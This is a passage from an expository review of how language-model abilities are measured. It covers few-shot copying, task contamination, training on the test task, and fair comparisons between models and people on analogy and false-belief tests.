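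They also argue that larger models or longer training probably won't remove the dependence on common tokens. That is a large extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion weights. The Llama models showed the same tendency, but they are also small compared with the leading models of 2026.

#### An answer missing from the prompt

In another of their tasks, Canada and Germany have swapped capitals. The model is told that Canada's capital is now Berlin and has to name Germany's. Copying can't produce "Ottawa", because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to recall Canada's real capital and then apply the swap. Performance on this task developed much later in training than sequence copying and fluctuated more, while performance on a word-translation task improved steadily with model size. Both tasks depend on knowledge from training, so success on them shows that a model can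 combine that knowledge with a pattern in the prompt.

### How well learned rules generalise

A model may follow a rule on questions that resemble the examples but fail when they look different. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a definition used in learning theory. Roughly, a learner *f* has learned a task if its error on a set of new questions *E* is very likely to be small:

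$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error and *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The condition has to hold even when the new questions and the examples come from different distributions. By this standard, a model that has learned to check short routes through small mazes should also be able to check routes through larger ones.

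De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks included finding a fixed string inside a longer one, deciding whether one string is the reverse of another, and adding up a vending machine's transactions. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had fully learned a task would score about 95%.

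With the best type of prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% on finding the string, 61% on reversal and 16% on the vending-machine sums. A simple method that labels each new case by the examples most similar to it scored 72% on reversal. Accuracy usually peaked with 50 to 100 examples, far more than a typical few-shot test includes. On one maze task, when the prompts had no instruction, the models averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Many of the failures with only two examples occurred because the models did not answer in the required format.

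In some prompts, De Wynter replaced the instruction with random words. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to the level reached with a proper instruction. So the examples must have taught the models something about the task, which is hard to reconcile with the view that examples only help a model recognise an instruction it half understood. But accuracy fell as the test questions became less like the examples, especially when the examples contained written reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not very robust, because the models rely too much on accidental patterns in the examples.

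Other experiments with artificial languages found limits to learning from examples. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that language models did worse on simple, randomly generated languages than n-gram models, which predict the next symbol by counting what followed the same few symbols earlier. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts with up to 1,536 examples from a formal language. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving well before they ran out of room for more examples.

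These studies cover small or older models, and de Wynter left out reasoning models. The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026 show that the failures of GPT-4o and its contemporaries do not reflect a general limit on learning from examples, though those scores came from systems built for the puzzles rather than ordinary chat models.

### Why some models learn new tasks

On the Bayesian account, examples help a model choose among the tasks in its training data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also concluded from theory that if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. This makes success on new tasks surprising. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the best strategy for the training objective would be to treat every prompt as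 one of the training tasks, yet models often infer a task they have never seen.

Experiments on small models trained on artificial data suggest that whether a model recognises a familiar task or learns a new one from the examples depends on the variety of tasks in its training. Gibson's team trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of random processes, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. With few processes, the model memorised them all and used the start of a sequence to identify which one had produced it. With many, it formed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for new processes. At intermediate numbers, the model first learned the general method and later lost it as it memorised the training processes. Gibson and colleagues found that task recognition and task learning used separate circuits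 in these models.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained models to infer a linear rule from 50 examples. Each rule corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was small, the models did badly on rules outside the range. Once it reached about 120 degrees, they did equally well in every direction, including those absent from training. An ideal Bayesian predictor limited to the training rules could at best have chosen the nearest one.

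Large language models train on a far wider variety of text, which might explain why they too can learn unfamiliar tasks from a prompt. But nobody has traced their training in this much detail, and natural text doesn't divide neatly into countable tasks.

### Where the copying concern holds

A model is most plausibly copying when the answer is a label from a short list, the examples show that list, and one example closely resembles the test question. The best evidence for copying comes from base models released between 2020 and 2022, such as GPT-J. Anyone reading an old few-shot score on film reviews has good reason to ask how the tester chose the examples and whether one label was more common among them.

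The concern that a model is copying its examples is much weaker when the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", to which a language model will answer 12. The examples follow an unusual rule, adding one to every sum, so the paper takes this answer as evidence against the view that models only repeat patterns from their training text. But it isn't ideal evidence against copying from the prompt, because 12 appears in the second example. Changing the last sum to 8 + 5 would fix this, because the right answer would be 14, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary addition would give 13.

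A model that answers 14 has used a pattern in the examples, but it has also applied the rule correctly to new numbers, as a person who worked out the rule would. It therefore makes little sense to treat pattern use and understanding as alternatives. The important questions are which pattern the model uses and how far that pattern generalises. A model that repeats the label beside the word "Delicious" will mislabel a review that praises the fish without complaining, while a model that has learned the benchmark's rule about complaints will correctly label reviews with and without them.

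Understanding in this sense can also be partial. A model might apply the add-one rule to two-digit numbers but not to six-digit ones. It would then have learned more than a list of answers but less than the full rule, and a tester could describe this by reporting accuracy for each number length. Niu's results with rare tokens and de Wynter's with unfamiliar questions are examples of partial understanding. They are good reasons to test models on questions that differ from the examples, but they don't show that few-shot success never reflects understanding.

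A zero-shot test removes the examples but keeps any superficial patterns in the questions. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell what follows from a metaphorical sentence. With a few examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B scored 93.7% on one set of metaphors and 85.9% when literal paraphrases replaced them. If metaphor were the difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier. The two sentences in each original question often differed by only a few words, and Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that shared words and sentence length affected accuracy more than metaphor did.

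A tester who worries about copying can keep the examples and add a control run in which their labels are random. Suppose a model scores 60% without examples, 82% with randomly labelled ones and 86% with correctly labelled ones. Most of the 26-point gain came from the format and from recognising the task, and at most about 4 points came from the right labels. If the score with random labels were 62% instead, nearly all of the gain would depend on the right labels. The tester would then need questions whose correct answer differs from the label of the most similar example, to find out whether the model had learned the rule or was copying the nearest answer.

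## Whether a zero-shot test is free of earlier practice

Leaving solved examples out of the prompt stops a model from copying them, but the model may have seen thousands of similar examples in training. The argument that zero-shot success shows general ability depends on the model having had no help with the task. Instruction-tuned models rarely meet this condition, because instruction tuning consists largely of practice on solved tasks. The open questions are how much of a zero-shot score comes from this practice, and whether it matters.

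### Moving examples from the prompt into the weights

A developer can turn almost any labelled dataset into instruction-tuning data. If the dataset contains messages to a shop, the developer would put an instruction such as "Is this a complaint, a question or praise?" before each message and train the model to produce the right label. The prompt then needs no examples, because training has already adjusted the weights to fit such examples.

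Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested whether such practice also helps with kinds of task the model hasn't practised. They used a base model with 137 billion weights and 62 public datasets, taking up to 30,000 training examples from each dataset and writing ten instructions for it. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). To test inference, they trained a model with every inference dataset left out, and they did the same with a separate model for each other cluster they tested.

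The tuned models, called FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 they beat GPT-3 even when it had examples in its prompt. Scores on held-out clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters to the training, and had not levelled off at seven clusters. Models trained on the same data without written instructions did much worse, so part of what FLAN learned was how to follow an instruction. But tuning lowered the held-out scores of models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

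In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a single model, T0, while holding out four kinds of task at once. T0 has 11 billion weights. It matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3, which is about 16 times as large, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The table gives the median accuracy over several wordings of the instruction.

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Before tuning | T0 |
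|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 50% | 51.8% | 81.2% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 50% | 55.0% | 90.8% |
| Winogrande (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 50% | 50.7% | 60.5% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 50% | 50.2% | 57.2% |
| HellaSwag (which ending fits best?) | 25% | 27.7% | 33.7% |

The gains on RTE and COPA are good evidence that practice on some tasks can produce ability on others. The HellaSwag results show that a model can gain much more from practice on the task itself. Sanh and colleagues also trained a version called T0+ on more datasets, including HellaSwag's own training questions. It scored 85.8%, 52 points above T0, and both results count as zero-shot. Some of that gap came from unhelpful wording, but T0 still trailed by 28 points when the prompt left out the instruction, scoring 57.9%.

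### How new a held-out task is

Holding out a cluster makes a task new only if the clusters are separate, and the two teams disagreed about how to separate them. When Wei's team tested inference, it also left paraphrase datasets, which ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, out of training. Sanh's team kept paraphrase in T0's training, arguing that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, while inference runs in only one direction. One member of the team checked two inference datasets and found almost no paraphrases among the pairs where one sentence followed from the other. This defence is reasonable, but both tasks require a model to compare two sentences and choose a label, so T0 had practised the form of the inference task even if it had not practised the content.

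Sanh's team acknowledged that some of its question-answering datasets probably contained inference questions too, and that checking them all was impractical. Pretraining data is even harder to check. Many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which are solved examples of a trivia test, and Sanh and colleagues suspect that such pages account for much of the zero-shot ability of language models. Pretraining data can also include the test itself. GPT-3's training data included the book collection that LAMBADA's passages came from, and OpenAI estimated that it contained 57% of the test passages, so GPT-3's score of 76.2% on LAMBADA without examples was based partly on text from its training data.

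FLAN and T0 were experiments, so the researchers could leave tasks out of training. A company that sells a model has a strong incentive to train it on any task its customers might want, so it is difficult to find a common kind of task that a commercial model has not been trained on.

### Task contamination

Researchers have long worried about test-data contamination, in which the test questions and their answers appear in the training data. Task contamination is broader and occurs when the training data contain solved examples of the same task, even if none of them is in the test. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for it in 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, using 16 classification datasets. They compared each dataset's release date with the date when the developer collected the model's training data. A model could have trained on examples from datasets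 released before that date, but probably not on those released afterwards.

Li and Flanigan counted a model as successful on a dataset if it beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. One alternative explanation is that newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan checked this with models fine-tuned for each task and found no relationship between those models' accuracy and a dataset's release date.

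They also asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign of contamination. That left 51 model-dataset pairs with no sign of contamination from either the dates or the generated examples. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

The way Li and Flanigan selected the pairs weakens this striking result. They didn't require the generated examples to match real ones, so a capable model could have been excluded because it understood the task well enough to invent examples. The remaining pairs mostly involve weaker models. Going by the dates and results in the paper, only two of the 51 involve GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest OpenAI model in the study. The open models, such as GPT-J and OPT, scored close to the majority baseline even on old datasets, so their failure on new ones is weak evidence of contamination.

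Li and Flanigan's search of training data was also inconclusive. Alpaca is LLaMA tuned on a small public set of instructions, which contained eight examples of one film-review task. Alpaca did 14.6% better than LLaMA on that task, but it did 24.2% better on another dataset for which the search found no examples. Tuning can therefore raise a score without practice on the task being tested.

Later results rule out the strongest reading, that models can do little without contamination. Models completed patterns in Niu's random sequences, and leading models can now work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Success on these games may still depend on practice, since developers can train models on similar ones, but it shows that a practised model can handle rules it hasn't been told.

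### Memorised data and few-shot tests

Contamination affects few-shot tests too, and adding examples may increase its effect. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the first part of an item from a public dataset and asked for the rest. They counted the item as memorised if GPT-4 reproduced the missing words exactly or nearly so. They tested 200 items from the training portion of each of four datasets, with 0 to 200 other items from the same dataset in the prompt.

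With no examples, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples, it reproduced 24% of the items in RTE and 75% of those in WNLI, a set of questions about pronouns. Golchin and colleagues also measured GPT-4's accuracy on the tasks with the same numbers of examples. On three datasets, accuracy rose with memorisation, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. On RTE, where GPT-4 reproduced the fewest items, adding examples lowered accuracy.

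The correlations look stronger than they are, because each rests on only five prompt sizes and any two quantities that both rise with the number of examples will correlate. GPT-4 could also have worked out some of the missing text. One WNLI item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the missing sentence is "Pete is very successful." A model could write this without having seen it before if it had learned from the examples that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name.

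They also found that GPT-4 was almost always more accurate on the items it could reproduce than on the others, both with and without examples. A zero-shot prompt may bring out less of what a model has memorised, but the model can still benefit from that memorisation.

### Comparing models after equal practice

If practice can't be removed, a tester can try to equalise it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on the test questions. Examples include adding instruction data to a base model's training text, or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. They compared 56 base models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They fitted this equation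 to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c*ₑ is the point at which models start to score above *r*. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests. Before this training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and all the Pythia models scored no better than guessing on either test. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well relative to the computation originally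 used to train them.

Both benchmarks had five examples in the prompt, which did not make up for the difference in earlier practice. On MMLU, much of that practice seems to have been in answering multiple-choice questions. Newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in the cloze format, which has no lettered options. With lettered options added, they led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised test questions would not explain why the advantage depended on the format.

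The mathematics result is harder to interpret because tuning on 600,000 problems might teach an older model mathematics that a newer one already knew. If so, equal scores after tuning would show that the two models could reach the same level with the same practice, but not that they were equally good at mathematics beforehand.

#### Reinforcement learning

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, partly avoid this problem by supplying almost no solutions. They first train each model by reinforcement learning on a single solved problem, then continue training on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding the model when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. A model can learn the form of the task this way while being given only one correct answer.

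They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning, some with reinforcement learning. The tuned versions' published scores were on average 27 points higher than the base model's. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, so much of the published gain seems to have come from familiarity with this kind of test. But one version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

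Models trained on a test's questions may have adapted to those questions. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training on half of one benchmark and testing on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. The result shows that the base model needed very little extra training to catch up, but it doesn't prove that the model could reason equally well from the start, because the training could have improved its reasoning as well as its familiarity with the task.

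### Usefulness and generality

Developers can reply that practice is legitimate. Dominguez-Olmedo's team compares it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. People who use a model also receive it with all its training, so a model that sorts complaints well because it has practised the task is still useful to them for that task.

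A zero-shot score can accurately show how well a model does a task even if the model has practised that task, as long as it did not just practise the quirks of the test. Skill with lettered options, for example, is of little use to someone who asks questions without them.

But the reply does not support the claim that a high score shows general ability, because that claim is about tasks the developer did not prepare the model for. A well-practised model may do badly on those tasks, or may carry out the familiar version of a task when the instruction asks for something else.

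*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives direct evidence that a test can be zero-shot even when training has given the model practice for it. The researchers chose web pages for training by how closely they resembled questions from particular benchmarks, then compared the resulting models with one trained on pages from a standard quality filter. Each model had 7 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

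| How the researchers chose the training text | Average on ten standard benchmarks | Average on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Resemblance to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Standard quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Choosing text that resembled the ten standard benchmarks gave the best average on those ten and the worst on the other 39. Removing text that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only about 0.2 points in a smaller experiment, so leaked questions were not the cause. Practice can also help on tasks it did not target. The model whose text resembled the 39 varied benchmarks did slightly better than the standard model on the other ten. FLAN similarly improved on held-out tasks when its training covered more task clusters.

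Screening the training data for test questions can't show whether an ability is general. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases. Even if such a check finds no matches, the model may still have practised the same kind of task many times.

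To claim that an ability is general, a tester needs scores on kinds of task that were left out of training. Usually only the developer knows which those are, so outside testers have to rely on tasks invented after the training data were collected. They can also give every model the same practice before comparing them, but then they are scoring tuned models that no user will receive.

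## What makes a comparison with people fair

Claims about a model's general ability often rest on a comparison with people, and differences in preparation can distort that comparison. Volunteers in a psychology experiment usually read instructions, try a practice question or two and learn whether they answered correctly. If a model is given only the question and scores lower, the missing preparation may explain the gap.

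Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. One of their cases concerns nested sentences like "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", in which "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples are unlikely to have taught a model English grammar, so the earlier failure was probably poor evidence about its grammar.

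### Following an instruction or doing the familiar task

A comparison can also go wrong because nobody has tested the people. Webson and Pavlick found that T0, GPT-3 and another model did about as well with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. They doubted that models used instructions as people do, but they had only assumed that people would do badly with misleading or irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*

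The underlying task was natural language inference. Each item had a passage, an instruction and a second sentence, and the answer was yes or no. There were 194 items with four kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | What came between the passage and the second sentence | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A request to judge whether the second sentence follows | 60 |
| Misleading | A request for another task, such as judging grammar | 50 |
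| Irrelevant | An unrelated remark, such as one about cooking fish flakes | 60 |
| Empty | Nothing | 24 |

Webson and colleagues chose sentences for the misleading items so that the two tasks had opposite answers. One passage states that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe. The instruction asks whether the next sentence shares many words with the passage, and that sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The answer is yes for someone following the instruction but no for someone judging whether the passage implies the sentence.

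Each participant answered one test item and then four control items, without feedback, to keep the test as close to zero-shot as possible for people. The team collected 597 responses and excluded 93 participants who finished suspiciously fast. Four instruction-tuned models received the same items.

People did what the misleading instructions asked. When they were asked to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, none of their answers matched the inference labels. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 matched those labels 60% of the time, and GPT-4 and T0++, a version of T0, matched them every time. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its behaviour varied a lot between instructions.

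People and models responded similarly to irrelevant instructions. When the instruction was a complaint about Middle English inflections, people still did the inference task with 79% accuracy, compared with 67% to 83% for the models. People also ignore useless instructions, so Webson and Pavlick had been wrong to count this against the models. Their other criticism, about misleading instructions, held up for most of the models. Training on inference may explain some of this, since Flan-T5 had it and T0++ did not. Webson and colleagues also acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural thing to do with two related sentences.

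#### People with feedback

In a small pilot, each student answered 32 items under a single instruction. After each answer, eight students were told whether it matched the inference label, even if their instruction asked for something else. One student with a paraphrase instruction soon switched to inference after getting this feedback, but paraphrase instructions kept misleading students who got none. Even with feedback, the grammar instruction confused one student, though another worked out that the real task was inference.

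Some students without feedback also reinterpreted the grammar instruction. All the sentences they saw were well formed, so they began to suspect that "grammatically correct" also covered whether the passage supported the sentence. These are only anecdotes, since so few students received each instruction, but they show how far a person's understanding of a task can shift during an experiment.

Webson and colleagues conclude that few-shot tests are probably the more productive way to study a model's competence. One reason, which they take from Lampinen, is that a bare question can leave the task unclear, though instruction tuning partly solves this. Their other reason, which applies to any model, is that giving people one question with no practice is contrived. Most psychology experiments don't work that way, and neither does learning from instructions elsewhere.

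They still want researchers to take zero-shot evidence seriously, because many experiments have found models insensitive to instructions. Their design suggests why few-shot tests can't replace zero-shot ones. If the labelled examples in the prompt all illustrate inference, a model can get full marks without using the instruction. To find out whether a model follows instructions, a tester has to leave the examples out or make them conflict with the instruction.

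### Which models suffer most from extra demands

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied an idea from developmental psychology to language models. A young child may fail a test because of demands unrelated to the ability being tested, such as remembering several facts or understanding the question, and these demands affect older children less. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights, expecting such demands to reduce the smaller models' performance more.

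The researchers tested grammar with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct method, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. In the explicit method, they asked the model to choose a sentence by answering "1" or "2". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%.

They measured the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

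$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{direct}}}{1-p_{\text{direct}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{explicit}}}{1-p_{\text{explicit}}}$$

Suppose a small model scores 80% when tested directly and 55% when asked an explicit question, while a large model scores 90% and 80%. The gaps are 1.19 and 0.81 in log-odds, so the explicit question hides more of the small model's ability.

The direct method generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The same happened when models predicted the last word of a passage, and when they chose the answer to a number puzzle from a list instead of writing it. Abilities also showed up earlier in the training of one model, OLMo 7B, when it was tested with the less demanding methods. A fourth task used trick questions, such as the price of a coat if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind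 first. On this task, the relationship between the gap and model size was not statistically significant. Pythia's gap also barely changed with size on three of the tasks, and neither Pythia nor OLMo did much better than chance on the explicit grammar question at any size.

Guessing alone can produce a large gap between a model's scores for choosing an answer and for writing one. A model without the tested ability can score 50% when it chooses between two answers but close to zero when it has to write one. In the grammar result, guessing gives 50% with either method, so that result is better evidence that a small model can have more ability than its answers show.

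### The dispute over letter-string analogies

It is harder to agree on which demands are irrelevant to an ability when the ability is reasoning. A long dispute on this point concerns puzzles such as:

```
a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?
```

In a simple letter-string puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3, with no solved examples in its prompt, beat the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string puzzle. They concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

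Critics replied with counterfactual tasks, which change a familiar assumption but leave the required reasoning the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses arithmetic in base 9 as an example. A model with a general method should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, and a drop suggests its method depends on the usual conditions. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to letter strings. They shuffled up to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the new alphabet with each problem. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. On more complex problems, people did poorly too.

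The people had solved an easy example and seen its answer before they started, while the models' main prompt had no example. This difference, which resembles the mismatch in the nested-grammar experiments, doesn't explain the result. Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt modelled on the human instructions, with a solved example, and all three models did better with the main prompt.

#### Whether the puzzles require counting

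Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed counting. They argued that solving a puzzle with a shuffled alphabet means converting letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. An invented puzzle of this kind, with a short alphabet on the first line, would be:

```
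t m b x e k r w h d p s

m b x e → m b x k
r w h d → ?
```

GPT-4 did worse than people on these letter puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, mostly using the code to find the letters' positions. It did this without being told to, and usually explained the rule correctly.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that such puzzles don't require counting. In the puzzle above, a solver only has to see that *k* follows *e* in this alphabet and that *p* follows *d*, which gives "r w h p". In their view, understanding "the next one" in an unfamiliar order is part of the ability under test, and calculating letter positions goes against the purpose of these puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb's team, arguing that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can do so easily by looking back at the printed alphabet.

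Webb's experiment also changed more than the model's ability to count. The prompt for plain GPT-4 asked for the answer with no explanation, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length. When that version didn't give a definite answer, the researchers reran it until it did. Its higher score may have come from the code, the written reasoning or both.

Lewis and Mitchell separately tested the simplest skill the puzzles require by asking the models which letter came before or after a given letter in each shuffled alphabet. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 found the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time. GPT-3 found the next letter 82% of the time. If a puzzle needs three such look-ups and errors are independent, GPT-3 would get all three right only 55% of the time, so failed look-ups could explain many of its mistakes. They can't explain GPT-4's mistakes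 unless it was much worse at several look-ups in a single answer than at one.

The fairest reading is that GPT-4 had the parts of the skill but couldn't reliably combine them without room to work through the problem. That is a real failure for a user who wants an immediate answer, but weak evidence that the model couldn't reason by analogy at all. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) explains the failures less favourably, attributing them to problems with abstraction and with recalling and re-representing knowledge.

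Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one cell missing. GPT-4 scored 81% when the gap was in the bottom right corner and 48% when it was elsewhere, while people scored 72% and 77%. Difficulty with counting is also a poor explanation for this drop, since GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in all nine cells of a simple grid. The original version, with the gap in the last cell, may have been unusually easy for a text predictor because the answer is also the natural continuation of the text.

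#### Models of 2026

These failures were found in models from 2022 and 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell did not include reasoning models. Newer models have largely overcome the counting problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test in which six models averaged 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Leading models can also work out the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3, which is a harder test of abstraction than a shuffled alphabet. It would be surprising if they still failed Lewis and Mitchell's simple puzzles when allowed to reason.

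Small models still struggle, even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved "next letter" puzzles after two examples but did worse when the first letter had to move back by one. On these backward puzzles, a Gemma model got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged last letter every time. Scoring each letter separately shows that the model could identify which letter to leave alone but had trouble stepping backwards.

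Newer models than those Webson's team tested also tend to do the familiar task. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared people and models on genuine riddles and altered ones. People reasoned literally more often than inventively, and models did the opposite. Reading too literally caused 57.6% of people's errors on the genuine riddles. Each group's habit suits some questions better than others, so a comparison that used only genuine riddles would misrepresent both.

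### False-belief tests

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child can keep track of what someone else believes. In a typical story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The child has to say where Maxi will look. Language models have often passed such tests, but small changes to the story can reveal that a model is using a shortcut. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Ullman's version of a story about a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. When he made the bag transparent, so that its owner could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still often gave the answer to the original story.

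Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. They used a light-demand method like Hu and Frank's, comparing the probabilities of the two locations as the next word of the story. Their 192 stories came from 12 scenarios with 16 variations each. In half the stories, the main character sees the object move and so has a true belief. In the last sentence, the character either "thinks" the object is in a place or "goes to get" it from there, depending on the variation.

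The table gives the accuracy of the OLMo 2 base models, whose training data did not contain these stories.

| Belief and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

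A test that used only false beliefs and the word "thinks" would make the 13B model look better than people, because it scored 93.8% and people scored 83% on false beliefs. With the same word, the model got only 18.8% of the true-belief stories right. It mostly named the original location whatever the character had seen, and its average over the two kinds of story was 56%, close to guessing.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" pushes a model towards attributing a mistaken belief to someone, because people tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" otherwise. They tested this on an instruction-tuned OLMo model by adding or removing its internal representation of the difference between the two wordings, and its answers mostly shifted as expected. They cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, as evidence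 that such verbs affect people in a similar way. However, the imbalance between true and false beliefs is much larger in models.

Light demands can therefore reveal what a model can do, but they can also make it look more or less capable than it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning versions were even more sensitive to the wording than base models, but scoring the next word gives a reasoning model no chance to write its usual chain of thought. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested written answers and reports that reasoning models did substantially better than the models of a few years ago, with almost perfect scores on stories about topics such as sarcasm and bluffing. It also warns that the best-known false-belief story is so famous that models may succeed on it through familiarity.

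### Whether lighter demands lower the standard

Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer demands isn't necessarily more lenient. In an arithmetic test, using larger numbers makes the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into stories means the test also requires reading. Removing the stories makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic without making the sums easier.

Removing the need to understand an unfamiliar request works when people agree on what the tested ability includes. Critics can reply that understanding such a request is part of general intelligence, so the test leaves out some of what they wanted to measure. People don't use a chat model by comparing the probabilities of two sentences, and a model that can rank them but can't say which is better has a less useful grasp of grammar than a person who can do both. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about children. Some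 argue that infants under two pass false-belief tests once the tests no longer depend on complex language, while others hold that only a test in language can show an understanding of false belief.

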